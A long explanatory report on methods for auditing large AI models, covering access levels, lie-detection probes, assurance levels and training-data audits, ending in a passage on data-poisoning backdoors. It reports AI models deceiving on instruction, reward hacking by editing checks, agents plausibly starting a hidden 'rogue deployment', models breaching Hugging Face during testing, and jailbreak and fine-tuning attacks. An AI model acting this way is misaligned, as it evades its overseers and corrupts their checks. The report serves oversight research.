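# Auditing large AI models: methods for catastrophic and everyday risks

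## What an audit of a large AI model examines

An audit of a large AI model is a systematic check of the model, the product around it or the company running it against stated claims or criteria. It ends in a conclusion that the auditor backs with evidence. The models are general-purpose ones, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A single model can write essays, answer medical questions, produce software and, increasingly, operate a computer by itself. Auditing is much older than AI. Accountants audit company books, and audits are routine for makers of drugs and medical devices. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) takes its definition from a software-engineering standard, which describes an audit as an independent evaluation of whether products and processes conform to the rules, plans and procedures that apply to them.

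Customers, insurers, investors and regulators want AI audits because they depend on these systems but cannot see inside the companies. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that publishing more information would not meet this need, because many of the relevant details are legitimately secret and take an expert to interpret. An auditor can examine the secret material and publish a conclusion that outsiders can use.

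### How developers build a large model

A large AI model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable values called weights. Training sets the weights, and no engineer writes the model's behaviour line by line, so an auditor can learn little about what the model will do by reading the program code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides development into six stages, each of which produces something an auditor can check.

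| Stage | What the developer does | What an auditor can check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data collection | Gathers an immense number of examples from across the internet, removes duplicates, filters out harmful material | Whether dangerous or private material remains; records of where the data came from |
| Pretraining | Trains the network on billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips | The plan for the training run; the computing power it used; the security of the weights |
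| Further training | Trains on chosen examples, rewards wanted outputs and penalises unwanted ones | What the developer rewarded; how capabilities and refusals changed |
| Integration | Puts the model into a product with an interface, filters, web access and other tools | Whether the filters work; what the tools let the model do |
| Release | Opens the product to staff, customers or the public | Who gets access to what; whether the decision followed the company's own policy |
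| Monitoring | Collects feedback, fixes problems, updates the product | Usage logs; incident reports; changes since the last audit |

Pretraining a language model consists mostly of training it to predict the next word of a text. The resulting model has broad knowledge but is awkward to use, and further training turns it into an assistant that follows instructions and declines some requests. Developers save copies, known as checkpoints, along the way, so "the model" is a family of related models. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares an early version tuned only to follow instructions with the version the company launched. The early version posed more risk in areas such as planning attacks and finding sellers of illegal goods. An audit result therefore applies to a particular copy, which the auditor has to identify.

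A model can also become more dangerous without any change to its weights. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, works backwards from an AI system's effects on the world to the decisions that produced them. It emphasizes "affordances", the resources and opportunities open to a system, such as an internet connection or a larger number of users. For example, a model that cannot add two six-digit numbers can do so once it has a browser and finds a calculator. The paper recommends that auditors examine any decision to widen a system's affordances, which would include connecting an old model to a new tool.

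### Audits, evaluations, red teaming and certification

An evaluation is a test that measures what a model can do or how it behaves. It is one kind of evidence in an audit, but companies often report evaluations as if they settled whether a model is safe. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on a set of tests somebody built. An auditor has to ask whether those tests are relevant to the claim.

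A developer's tests may not show what a model can do, even when the developer ran them carefully. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish capability, the range of things a system could do, from propensity, what it tends to do. A chatbot that refuses to write something harmful may write it after a user rephrases the request. A test of refusals under ordinary questioning therefore measures propensity, and reading its score as a measure of capability would underestimate what the chatbot can do.

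In adversarial testing, or red teaming, testers look for failures from an attacker's point of view. A successful attack proves that a failure is possible but gives little evidence of how often it happens. An unsuccessful search may only mean that the testers lacked time or skill. OpenAI described its own red teaming of GPT-4 as useful but not a comprehensive evaluation of all possible risks.

Certification is a formal decision that something meets a fixed standard. In *Auditing AI Behavior*, Diakopoulos (2026) lists it among the uses of an audit, alongside enforcing regulations and contesting a company's claims. Sharkey and colleagues thought that many areas of AI safety did not yet have a standard worth certifying against, so they count open-ended risk assessment as auditing, as well as compliance checks.

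Audits also differ in who performs them. In an internal audit, the developer's staff examine a model that they did not build themselves. When a product team examines its own work, Diakopoulos suggests calling it "evaluation" or "assurance" instead. In a third-party audit, an outside organisation examines the model. Internal auditors can see training data and intermediate versions and can step in before release. External auditors have traditionally seen much less, sometimes only the model's answers, but they are freer of the commercial pressure that Brundage and colleagues describe, under which safety teams narrow their questions or sign off early to meet a launch date. Raji and colleagues consider the two kinds of audit complementary, since an internal audit produces documents that an external auditor can later examine.

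### Claim, criterion, evidence, conclusion

Every audit has four parts: a claim, a criterion for judging it, evidence and a conclusion. The claim might be a developer's statement that its model does not help a novice make a biological weapon.

This claim is too vague to check. "This model" could mean the public product with all its filters, or a helpful-only version, which the developer has trained to answer without refusing so that testers can measure capability apart from safeguards. "Novice" could mean anyone from a school-leaver to a chemistry graduate. "Help" needs a comparison, because libraries and search engines already offer some. The usual comparison is uplift, which is how much better people do with the model than with the resources they would otherwise have. A testable version of the claim might be that people with no laboratory training who use the public product get no materially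 further towards producing a dangerous pathogen than similar people who have only the internet.

The criterion defines "materially", for example as a maximum difference in the share of participants who complete a set of laboratory steps. The auditor needs it before the results come in, because otherwise the company can call any result acceptable. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI sometimes lack quantitative thresholds.

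Several kinds of evidence could bear on the claim. Written questions test whether the model has the relevant knowledge, but not whether a beginner could use that knowledge in a laboratory. Biologists can judge whether the model's advice is correct and hard to find elsewhere. A trial that gives one group the model and another only the internet comes closest to measuring uplift directly. Testers can also attack the filters to see how much effort it takes to get around them. A poor result on any capability test could mean that the model cannot do the task or that the testers did not bring out its best performance.

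An audit's conclusion states how far the evidence supports the claim, possibly only in part, and for which version of the model. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers released new models with additional safeguards in 2025, after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. These developers now claim that the safeguards stop the model from helping, rather than that the model cannot help, so most of the evidence about the model's knowledge no longer bears on the claim. Brundage and colleagues want each conclusion to include its assumptions and to expire when they no longer hold, which may be within days or weeks for a frequently updated product.

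### The model, the product and the company

The weapon example involves both a model and a product. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a product that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. An audit of the model examines its capabilities and tendencies, whereas an audit of the product examines what users encounter, including filters and the hidden instructions that the company adds to each conversation. These additions can raise or lower risk. For example, Sharkey and colleagues describe a model that cannot mount cyberattacks but may gain some ability to do so if its hidden instructions contain the manual for an attack tool.

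An audit also depends on what the product is for. Raji and colleagues borrow the idea of "intended use" from medical regulation, where it determines how strict the controls on a device must be. The same image-recognition program could carry very different risks depending on whether it looks for cats or tumours.

The third thing an audit examines is the company. Auditors look at who can copy the weights, how staff use unreleased models, who may stop a launch and whether anyone has ever done so. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which someone tests one component in isolation and treats the result as true of the whole. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's models autonomously breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during safety testing. An audit of released products alone would miss the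 relevant safeguards, which were how OpenAI isolated the test and who was watching.

### Catastrophic risks and everyday harms

Large models raise two kinds of concern, which auditors need different evidence to assess. Catastrophic risks are severe, rare and mostly unprecedented, such as a pandemic that began with an AI system's advice, a cyberattack that disables a power grid, or AI agents that escape human control. Everyday harms, including discrimination, false information and damage to users' mental health, already occur in ordinary use and affect very many people.

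Auditors of catastrophic AI risk lack the accident records that aviation has. Raji and colleagues cite a rate of one commercial airline accident per two million flights, which investigators could calculate by counting past crashes. Nobody can compute a comparable rate for AI-assisted pandemics unless such pandemics occur, so auditors have to break the feared event into steps and test whether a model could contribute to each. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting evidence is uneven. Some risks, such as harms from AI-generated media, now have robust empirical support, while others rest on modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theoretical analysis.

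Everyday harms already happen, but they are difficult to count and to trace to a cause. One false answer tells an auditor almost nothing about a product that gives millions of answers a day. The auditor needs to know how often false answers occur and whether the rate is worse for some groups of people than for others. For a catastrophic capability, by contrast, a single convincing demonstration may be enough to act on. Slow harms are even harder to detect. If a chatbot deepens some users' loneliness over several months, no test of single answers will reveal it, so an auditor needs records of real use and a comparison with similar people who did not use the chatbot. Diakopoulos cites a warning from earlier research that some of AI's effects on society cannot be audited at all.

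Audits for catastrophic risks and audits for everyday risks draw on the same small pool of people, computing power and access, so time spent testing for cyberattacks leaves less for testing medical advice. Testers told Axios that they sometimes get days with a model before release instead of the weeks they used to get, often through a connection that they share with other testers and that has a usage cap. Harder tests also cost more. The head of one evaluation company said that a tougher cybersecurity test would require buying unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each.

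Some influential work deals with this by narrowing its scope. Sharkey and colleagues focus on extreme risks and set bias and fairness aside. The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* leaves out bias and privacy, which the 2025 edition covered, because other bodies assess them. This division of labour is defensible if those bodies get comparable access to the models. Brundage and colleagues propose broader audits that cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social effects such as addiction to AI or the facilitation of self-harm.

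### From face analysis to frontier models

The audits that made the method well known concerned an everyday harm. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% and 86.2% of two existing photo collections for such tests, so the researchers built a new one, balanced by gender and skin type. The programs misclassified darker-skinned women up to 34.7% of the time, and lighter-skinned men at most 0.8% of the time. The researchers needed only the programs' answers from the companies, because the failure was frequent and each photograph had a known label to check against.

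Publicizing the original audit seems to have led companies to improve their systems. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) found that all three audited companies, IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, released new versions within seven months, and that their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the original audit had not covered, still had error rates of 31.37% and 22.50% for the same group. This was not a controlled experiment, and the companies differed in other ways. The improvement was also narrow, possibly because companies simply fix what auditors measure. *Saving Face* (2020) found that Microsoft and Amazon had small gaps between groups on gender classification, which had by then been publicly audited for both companies, but large gaps on other tasks.

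Those audits examined products already in use. In 2020, Raji and colleagues, most of them then at Google, proposed that companies audit their own systems before launch in five stages: set the scope, map the people and parts involved, collect the documents, test the system, and reflect on whether to go ahead. They described the process as "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical", and they wanted companies to be able to abandon a product as a result.

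Outside testing for catastrophic capabilities began in earnest with GPT-4. OpenAI brought in more than 50 experts in fields from chemistry to nuclear risk to test the model. It also let the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose evaluation team later became the independent organisation METR, test whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help. The Center concluded that it probably could not yet. But the testers could not train the model further for the task and never had the final version, so their conclusion was about an earlier version than the one released to the public.

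Three years later, METR had far better access and reached a more worrying conclusion. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which also drew on non-public information about how the companies use them. It concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. Such access still depends largely on the companies' consent, but MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that Illinois will require large developers to commission third-party audits from January 2028.

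## How much access, data and computing power an auditor needs

The outside testers of GPT-4 could not train it further, so they could not find out whether extra training would have enabled it to copy itself. Limited access restricts which failures an auditor can find, which makes a clean result weaker evidence that the model is safe.

### The ladder of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes several levels of access, starting with black-box access, where the auditor sends inputs and reads outputs. With this access, an auditor can run a set of test questions, attack the model by hand, or use a program to try thousands of prompts and keep the ones that work. But the auditor can't examine the parts of a product separately. If a chatbot refuses a question about nerve agents, the auditor can't tell whether the model declined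 or a filter blocked the answer. The difference would matter if someone stole the weights, because the thief would not have to run the filter.

With grey-box access, the auditor also gets some internal values, typically the probabilities the model assigned to possible next words. These make it much easier to search for attacks. A black-box search records only that the model refused again, but the probabilities might show that one rewording made a harmful answer a thousand times more likely, so the auditor can build on that rewording.

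White-box access gives an auditor the model's weights, its internal activity and the ability to train it further. It also provides gradients, which show how a small change to the input would change the output. An attack program can use gradients to find changes that make a failure more likely. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish, so a human tester is unlikely to think of them. They can matter even for a product that the public uses only as a black box, because some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from white-box searches on openly available models and then worked on the closed ones.

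Fine-tuning a model (training it further) lets an auditor look for capabilities that the developer has suppressed but not removed. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety training. An auditor who can only send prompts might never see how the model behaves after such fine-tuning.

Internal activity can also provide evidence that a problem is absent. Suppose an auditor worries that a chatbot adapts its answers to flatter conservative or liberal users. With black-box access, the auditor can compare many answers and find no difference, but the next question might still produce one. An auditor with white-box access can also train a classifier to predict the user's politics from the model's internal activity. If no classifier could do this, the model would have no information on which to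 base the flattery. The auditor can try only some classifiers, though, so their failure is evidence against flattery but not proof.

Outside-the-box access covers the material surrounding a model, namely its code, training data, documents, deployment details and internal test results. It is separate from the levels of access to the model itself, since an auditor could have the weights without any of the documents, or the reverse. It saves auditors from having to rediscover information such as fine-tuning settings, which a developer may have spent months finding. It also helps them trace problems to their source, such as an unrepresentative group of people whose ratings were used to train the model.

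Auditors cannot detect some risks without this access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. Such tests also could not establish whether a company's monitors cover all its internal uses of a model. Apollo has an interest here because it is moving towards embedded assessment, in which outsiders work with access like an employee's, but its point about timing still holds.

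### The dispute over black-box access

Casper and colleagues conclude that black-box audits are insufficient when the stakes call for close scrutiny. Auditors can't test every possible input, so they choose the ones they think are relevant, and the results depend on those choices. Without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can rule out a failure. A developer who knows the tests can also adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. A weak audit may do harm by giving regulators and the public unjustified confidence.

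*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) calls black-box access the necessary minimum for an audit. Such access gives concrete evidence about the system under audit, works the same way regardless of the system's internal design, and avoids some of the risks of stronger access. This position is compatible with that of Casper and colleagues, who never suggest skipping black-box tests, because Cen and Alur leave open when an auditor needs more access.

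Developers' main objections to deeper access are that it could expose trade secrets, compromise the privacy of people whose data the company holds, and lead to theft of the model. While lobbying the European Union over its draft AI Act in 2021, Google argued that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than access to source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated, but they take the risk of leaks seriously because a stolen model could also endanger the public.

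The proposed protections against leaks are technical, physical and legal. The technical protection is an interface that lets auditors run white-box analyses on the developer's servers without being able to copy the weights. Auditors could also develop their tests on a mock model and then submit them to run on the real one. For physical protection, auditors would work in a secure room at the company, much as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear sites. Legal protection would come from confidentiality agreements and conflict-of-interest rules like those for financial auditors. Developers already accept a similar risk from their own staff, whom competitors regularly try to hire.

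These protections are incomplete. An interface that returns the wrong combination of internal values could let someone reconstruct the weights, and nobody had yet designed one that was flexible, comprehensive and secure. Later work on secure enclaves and cryptographic proofs tries to solve this problem. But researchers have also used ordinary black-box interfaces to infer characteristics of a model, extract training data and train imitations, so security is a reason for careful arrangements at every level of access, not just the deeper ones. Casper and colleagues suspect that developers also limit access because a thorough audit might expose poor performance or poor risk management.

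### Measuring what each resource buys

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) varies access, data and compute together and measures how well an audit does with each combination. Most of this debate treats access as the only resource an auditor might lack.

The experiments replace the human auditor with a "probe", a small neural network trained to carry out one audit task. The probe takes in whatever information the auditor has about the model under audit and produces an estimate, such as the probability that a given reply is a lie. The researchers already know the right answers, so they can score it. They then change three settings:

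- access, which starts with the model's output alone, then adds its numerical score or word probabilities, then its hidden layers (the intermediate stages of its calculation), beginning with the one nearest the output
- data, meaning the number of queries or transcripts
- computing power, which they define as the number of adjustable parameters in the probe

For each combination, they train the probe from scratch 64 times, with different random choices each time. They then draw curves of equal performance, like contour lines on a map. If a curve connects "much access, few queries" with "little access, many queries", the auditor can trade one resource for the other. If it runs parallel to the access axis, more access does not improve the audit. The scores are a lower bound, since a better-designed probe might do more with the same resources.

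The first task was to estimate a model's fairness gap, which is how much more often it gives a favourable answer to one group than to another. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data with five input values each, and pushed some towards larger gaps and others towards smaller ones. The probe received between 4 and 100 queries and their answers. More queries reduced its average error by 4 to 10 percentage points for all but the smaller probes. A larger probe reduced the error by 2 to 10 points, and more access by only 1 to 3 points.

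This is to be expected, because the gap is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs. If each group's rate were near one half, an auditor who simply compared two people from each group would have a standard error of about 50 percentage points, which would fall to about 10 with fifty people from each. Access to the model's internals does little to reduce this error. Subtracting two averages also takes almost no computing power, so the benefit of a larger probe may come partly from the design of the experiment.

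**Manipulated answers.** In the second task, a dishonest developer receives a query and returns the model's response to a different input. For example, an auditor might ask how a lending program would treat a particular applicant, and the company might instead pass off the program's answer about a similar applicant who got the opposite decision. Goyal and colleagues built 1,500 more small classifiers and chose each substitute input to be similar to the real query but produce the opposite answer with about the same confidence.

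They measured success by AUROC, the probability that the probe rates a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. With only the yes-or-no answer, the probe stayed at about 0.50 regardless of its size or the number of queries. Averaged over the amounts of data and probe sizes, the model's numerical score added 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the first hidden layer another 0.05, probably because it is closest to the input and retains traces of it that later layers have lost. More data stopped helping much after about 100 queries per model.

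The result depends on how carefully the developer cheats. In an earlier version of the experiment, the substitute was the nearest input with the opposite answer. Such inputs tended to lie close to the model's decision boundary, where its confidence is low, so an auditor could detect the cheating almost perfectly from the numerical score alone. A more sophisticated developer might also fake the internal activity, which would be more difficult but would make the cheating harder to detect.

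**Lies by language models.** The third task used four real language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters (Mistral Small 3.1, Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5). The replies came from an existing collection in which each model had a hidden instruction either to answer truthfully or to deceive. For instance, when Llama was instructed to deceive and asked whether Bishkek is the name of a city, it replied that Bishkek was a traditional Kyrgyz dish. The probe received the question and the reply but not the hidden instruction. The scores below are the largest probe's AUROC, averaged over the four models.

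| What the probe received | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text only | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Text and word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| The same, plus the hidden layer nearest the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| The same, plus five deeper layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

Most of the benefit of examining the models' internal activity came from a single layer. With 3,000 transcripts, a probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. Recording the four models' internal activity on all the transcripts for this test took only 2.4 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for an hour), so computing power was hardly a constraint.

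The probes did much worse on kinds of lies absent from their training data. With all the layers and 3,000 transcripts, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, so an auditor who saw only the first figure would badly overrate the method. In one of the new settings, a user states a harmful purpose and asks a multiple-choice question about a dangerous subject, and the model picks an option that differs from its usual answer. The probes for Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47 in this setting, no better than guessing. For probes with hidden layers, adding transcripts made transfer slightly worse on average, plausibly because the probes learned details specific to the instructed lies.

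### When one resource can replace another

More queries can substitute for access when the outputs already contain the information the auditor wants and the only problem is noise, as with the fairness gap. More queries could not substitute for access with the manipulated answers, because a yes-or-no answer gave no usable sign of which input had produced it.

In lie detection, whether more data could make up for shallower access depended on the model. On Mistral, 3,000 transcripts with word probabilities gave a score of 0.88, better than the 0.85 from 100 transcripts with one hidden layer. On Qwen, word probabilities scored 0.88 and the hidden layer scored 0.98, even though the word probabilities came from thirty times as many transcripts. A regulator who based an access rule on Mistral would therefore get it wrong for Qwen, and an auditor cannot know how much data would replace deeper access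 to a new model without first having that access.

Goyal and colleagues hope that such curves will help auditors and companies negotiate access. A company that will not open its model's internals, for example, might offer more queries instead. That could suit a fairness audit, but it would not suit an auditor who suspects the company of doctoring the model's answers.

These numbers probably do not apply to frontier models. Two of the three tasks used networks with five inputs, a yes-or-no output and fewer than a thousand parameters, whereas a frontier model produces long texts and takes actions. The third used much larger models, but the lies were labelled and mostly told on instruction. An auditor looking for spontaneous deception in a new model has no such labelled examples to train on, and the poor transfer results suggest that a substitute dataset may not work.

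The experiment also covers only part of what auditors ask for. The highest level of access it tested was to hidden layers, so the diminishing returns it found do not apply to fine-tuning, gradient-based attacks or company documents. It measured computing power by the size of a very small probe, while testers of frontier models need computing power mainly to run the model repeatedly through long tasks. Its method of asking which resource limits a particular audit, instead of demanding the same access for every audit, will probably generalise.

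### Four levels of assurance

Readers of an audit also need to know how much it relied on trust in the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, each with more access, time and independence than the one before. They acknowledge that their cost estimates are rough.

| Level | Time and cost | Main access | What it can detect | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
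| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several model versions through an interface; word probabilities and written reasoning; the option to switch off filters; a few internal documents | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in safeguards | Capabilities that need sophisticated elicitation; anything the company conceals |
| 2: moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Grey-box access; samples of logs and training data; safety documents; staff interviews | Negligence; selective reporting of good results; practice that departs from policy | Problems in systems outside the sample; secret training runs; skilled fraud |
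| 3: high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models; authority to examine any process; continuous monitoring | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; tampered hardware |
| 4: very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records; unannounced inspections; several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

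At the first level, the auditor accepts most of the company's statements without checking them. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with new kinds of cyberattack. That finding would provide little information about the company's other models. At the second level, the auditor relies mainly on evidence it gathers itself, for example by repeating some of the company's tests, but still assumes that the company is not actively deceiving anyone. Only the fourth level is meant to convince a reader who believes the company would cheat whenever it could. Brundage and colleagues compare this level to the verification of arms-control treaties.

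They recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits to reach level 1. They expected level 2 to become practical by mid-2026, given investment in protecting companies' secrets, and thought levels 3 and 4 might be ready in 2027 if serious funding began soon.

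The scheme grades confidence in a whole company, so it does not specify what an auditor needs in order to check a particular claim. A level 1 audit with many queries might establish whether a product treats two groups equally, but not whether the company supplied the same model it sells. Auditors are supposed to verify that from level 2 upwards.

### Obstacles to testing from a distance

Most real audits don't reach even the first level. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators at the end of 2025 had the same access as ordinary users, and only a few had early or privileged access. Some government institutes had begun to use a model's written reasoning and internal documents in their tests.

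Testers told Axios that caps on use are one practical problem. Brundage and colleagues regard an interface with permissive rate limits as part of the minimum an auditor needs. Low limits most hinder audits that require many queries, such as those measuring a small difference between groups. They also hinder tests of AI agents, where a single attempt at a task may take hundreds of calls to the model.

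The product may also change. A company may alter the filters and tools around a model, or send requests to different models depending on the user or the time of day. A three-week test through a public interface may therefore combine results from several products, and the auditor may have no way to tell. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to develop statistical signatures of a model to confirm that the version they tested is the one in use. Companies also frequently update systems without giving outsiders access to reassess them.

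Remote testing also exposes the auditor's methods, because a company that can read the auditor's queries can learn what the test contains and train its next model to pass it. Brundage and colleagues therefore want test environments that the company can neither observe nor influence. They also want the company's own secrets protected. If a company refuses access without a good reason, they think the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do, rather than leave the matter out of the report.

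## Auditing the training data

Many of a model's problems begin in its training data, and some are easier to find there than in the model's answers. But a language model's training data can contain trillions of tokens (words or parts of words), far more than anyone could read. An auditor therefore has to decide what to look for and choose a method that can find it.

| What the auditor looks for | Why it matters | A way to look |
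| --- | --- | --- |
| Illegal or private material | Holding it may be a crime; the model may repeat it to users | Compare files with known illegal ones; search for names, addresses and account numbers |
| Copyrighted works | The owners may have a legal claim | Search for passages from the works |
| Leaked test questions | The model may have memorised the answers, which makes its test scores misleading | Search for the questions |
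| Hazardous science | The model may learn to help someone build a weapon | Run a classifier, then ask experts to review what it flags |
| Planted text | An attacker can use it to give the model a hidden behaviour | Look for odd phrases that recur; check where documents came from |
| Tasks that reward bad behaviour | The model learns to cheat | Submit a cheating answer and see whether it earns the reward |

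The tasks in the last row come from the later stages of training. In a programming task, for instance, a model might get a reward whenever its program passes automatic checks. If the model can also get the reward by editing the checks, training may teach it to do so. An auditor would not find this problem by searching the training text, and so needs the tasks and the code that scores them.

### Indexes, duplicates and classifiers

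Scanning a whole corpus for every phrase would take too long, so auditors need an index. Liu, Blanton and colleagues built one for OLMo, a family of language models with public training data (*OLMoTrace*, 2025). The index covers 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. It lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that starts there, which puts all copies of a phrase next to one another. A computer can then find them in just over forty steps by repeatedly halving the section of the list it searches.

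OLMoTrace uses this index to trace a model's answer to possible sources. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data and keeps the most unusual ones. It then fetches up to ten documents for each and ranks them by relevance to the conversation. In a test on 98 conversations, this took an average of 4.46 seconds per answer on a server without graphics processors. A developer with private training data could offer auditors the same kind of search without handing over the data.

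Liu and colleagues warn that a match doesn't prove that the document caused the answer. In one of their examples, OLMo solved a problem from a 2024 mathematics competition, and a line of its working appeared word for word in the training data. The line calculated the number of ways to choose four things from ten. Many other problems need the same calculation, so an auditor could not conclude from the match that the competition problem had leaked.

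Exact matching also misses reworded text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code after renaming the variables. Each new name interrupted the match, so OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 percentage points below a rival method on a measure of how highly each ranked the true source, for snippets longer than 15 tokens. Exact matching would probably miss a translated or paraphrased test question for the same reason.

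Duplicates matter because models memorise repeated text more readily, and because deleting one copy of an illegal file leaves the others in place. A program can find exact copies by computing a short fingerprint, or hash, of each document and looking for matches. To find near-copies, it can break documents into short overlapping phrases and count how many phrases two documents share.

To find documents on a subject such as hazardous biology, an auditor can use a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to score new documents. Even an accurate classifier raises many false alarms when hazardous documents are rare. Suppose 32,000 of 3.2 billion documents are hazardous, and a classifier catches 95% of these while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest. It would flag about 30,000 hazardous documents and 3.2 million harmless ones, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged documents would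 be hazardous. The auditor would need to filter them with a second, more precise classifier before asking experts to read any.

### Child abuse images in LAION-5B

The best-known discovery of illegal training data was in LAION-5B, a public collection of links to billions of captioned images used to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. According to Fortune (2023), David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory began searching it in September 2023, after another researcher noticed suspicious keywords. LAION, the non-profit that compiled the collection, had claimed to use "rigorous filters" against illegal content.

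SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023) reports that Thiel's team used hashing, which gives each image a fingerprint. Investigators can compare these fingerprints with those of known abuse images, so nobody has to look through billions of pictures. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* reports 3,226 suspected instances, 1,008 of which outside organisations had validated. The true number is probably higher, because the team checked only part of the collection and fingerprints cannot identify abuse images that nobody has catalogued.

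LAION took the dataset down and released it again in 2024 with thousands of links removed, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online* (2024). Removing the links did not change the models already trained on the images. Thiel's team could audit the dataset only because LAION had published it. If a company had held the same collection privately, the team would have needed its permission to search it.

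### Extraction and membership inference

An auditor who lacks access to the training data can try to extract memorised text from the model. The usual method is to supply the beginning of a passage and check whether the model continues it word for word. A long match is strong evidence that the model was trained on the text, or on something that quoted it at length, because a model is very unlikely to reproduce a page of a novel by chance.

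*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) found that Meta's Llama 3 and later Llama models, whose weights are public, had memorised some books about ten times more thoroughly than the researchers' worst-case estimates. The researchers could reconstruct a highly memorised book starting from a single passage of its text. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) attempted to extract fourteen books from four commercial models available only through the companies' interfaces. In most cases the researchers obtained near-verbatim text from at least part of the first chapter, after which the model often diverged from the book.

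They describe their results as a loose lower bound. A different prompt might have extracted more, and a model may train on a book without memorising any of it. Failure to extract a book is therefore weak evidence that the developer left it out.

Membership inference does not require the model to reproduce a record verbatim. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) defined the task as deciding whether a given record was in a model's training set, using black-box access to the model. They trained a second model to distinguish the first model's responses to its training examples from its responses to new ones. For a language model, the simplest test uses grey-box access to measure how well the model predicts a text. Unusually good predictions suggest that the text was in the training data, although the model may also predict a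 standard legal clause well because thousands of similar clauses exist.

Membership inference can miss texts that were in the training set (false negatives) or wrongly flag texts that were not (false positives). False positives matter most when an auditor is accusing a company. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that the attacks frequently misclassify close neighbours of training examples as training examples. They describe a scenario in which an auditor takes such evidence to court and the company undermines it by showing how often the method fails on similar items.

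Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that nobody can establish the false positive rate of such an attack on a real model. The accuser would need to know how the model would treat the disputed text if it had not trained on it, which requires either the exact contents of the training set or a second, very expensive training run without the text. Articles published after training ended are a poor comparison group because they cover newer events and use newer words, so a method could score well just by telling old articles from new ones. An error rate measured on a research model with known training data may not carry over to another model or another kind of text.

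Zhang and colleagues consider extraction, watermarked data and canaries sound alternatives. Canaries are special strings that an owner plants in their data. For example, an author could generate 1,000 random strings, pick one at random and publish it on a web page. A model that never trained on that string has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of rating it more probable than each of the other 999. The random choice gives the test a known error rate, which ordinary membership inference lacks. But canaries work only if owners plant them before the developer collects the data, and the developer's filters may remove them as nonsense. A later section covers proofs supplied by the developer.

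### Two hundred and fifty planted documents

Anyone who can edit a public web page may be able to add text to a model's training data. An attacker can use such text to install a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a chosen trigger phrase. Researchers used to assume that the attacker had to control a certain percentage of the data, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison.

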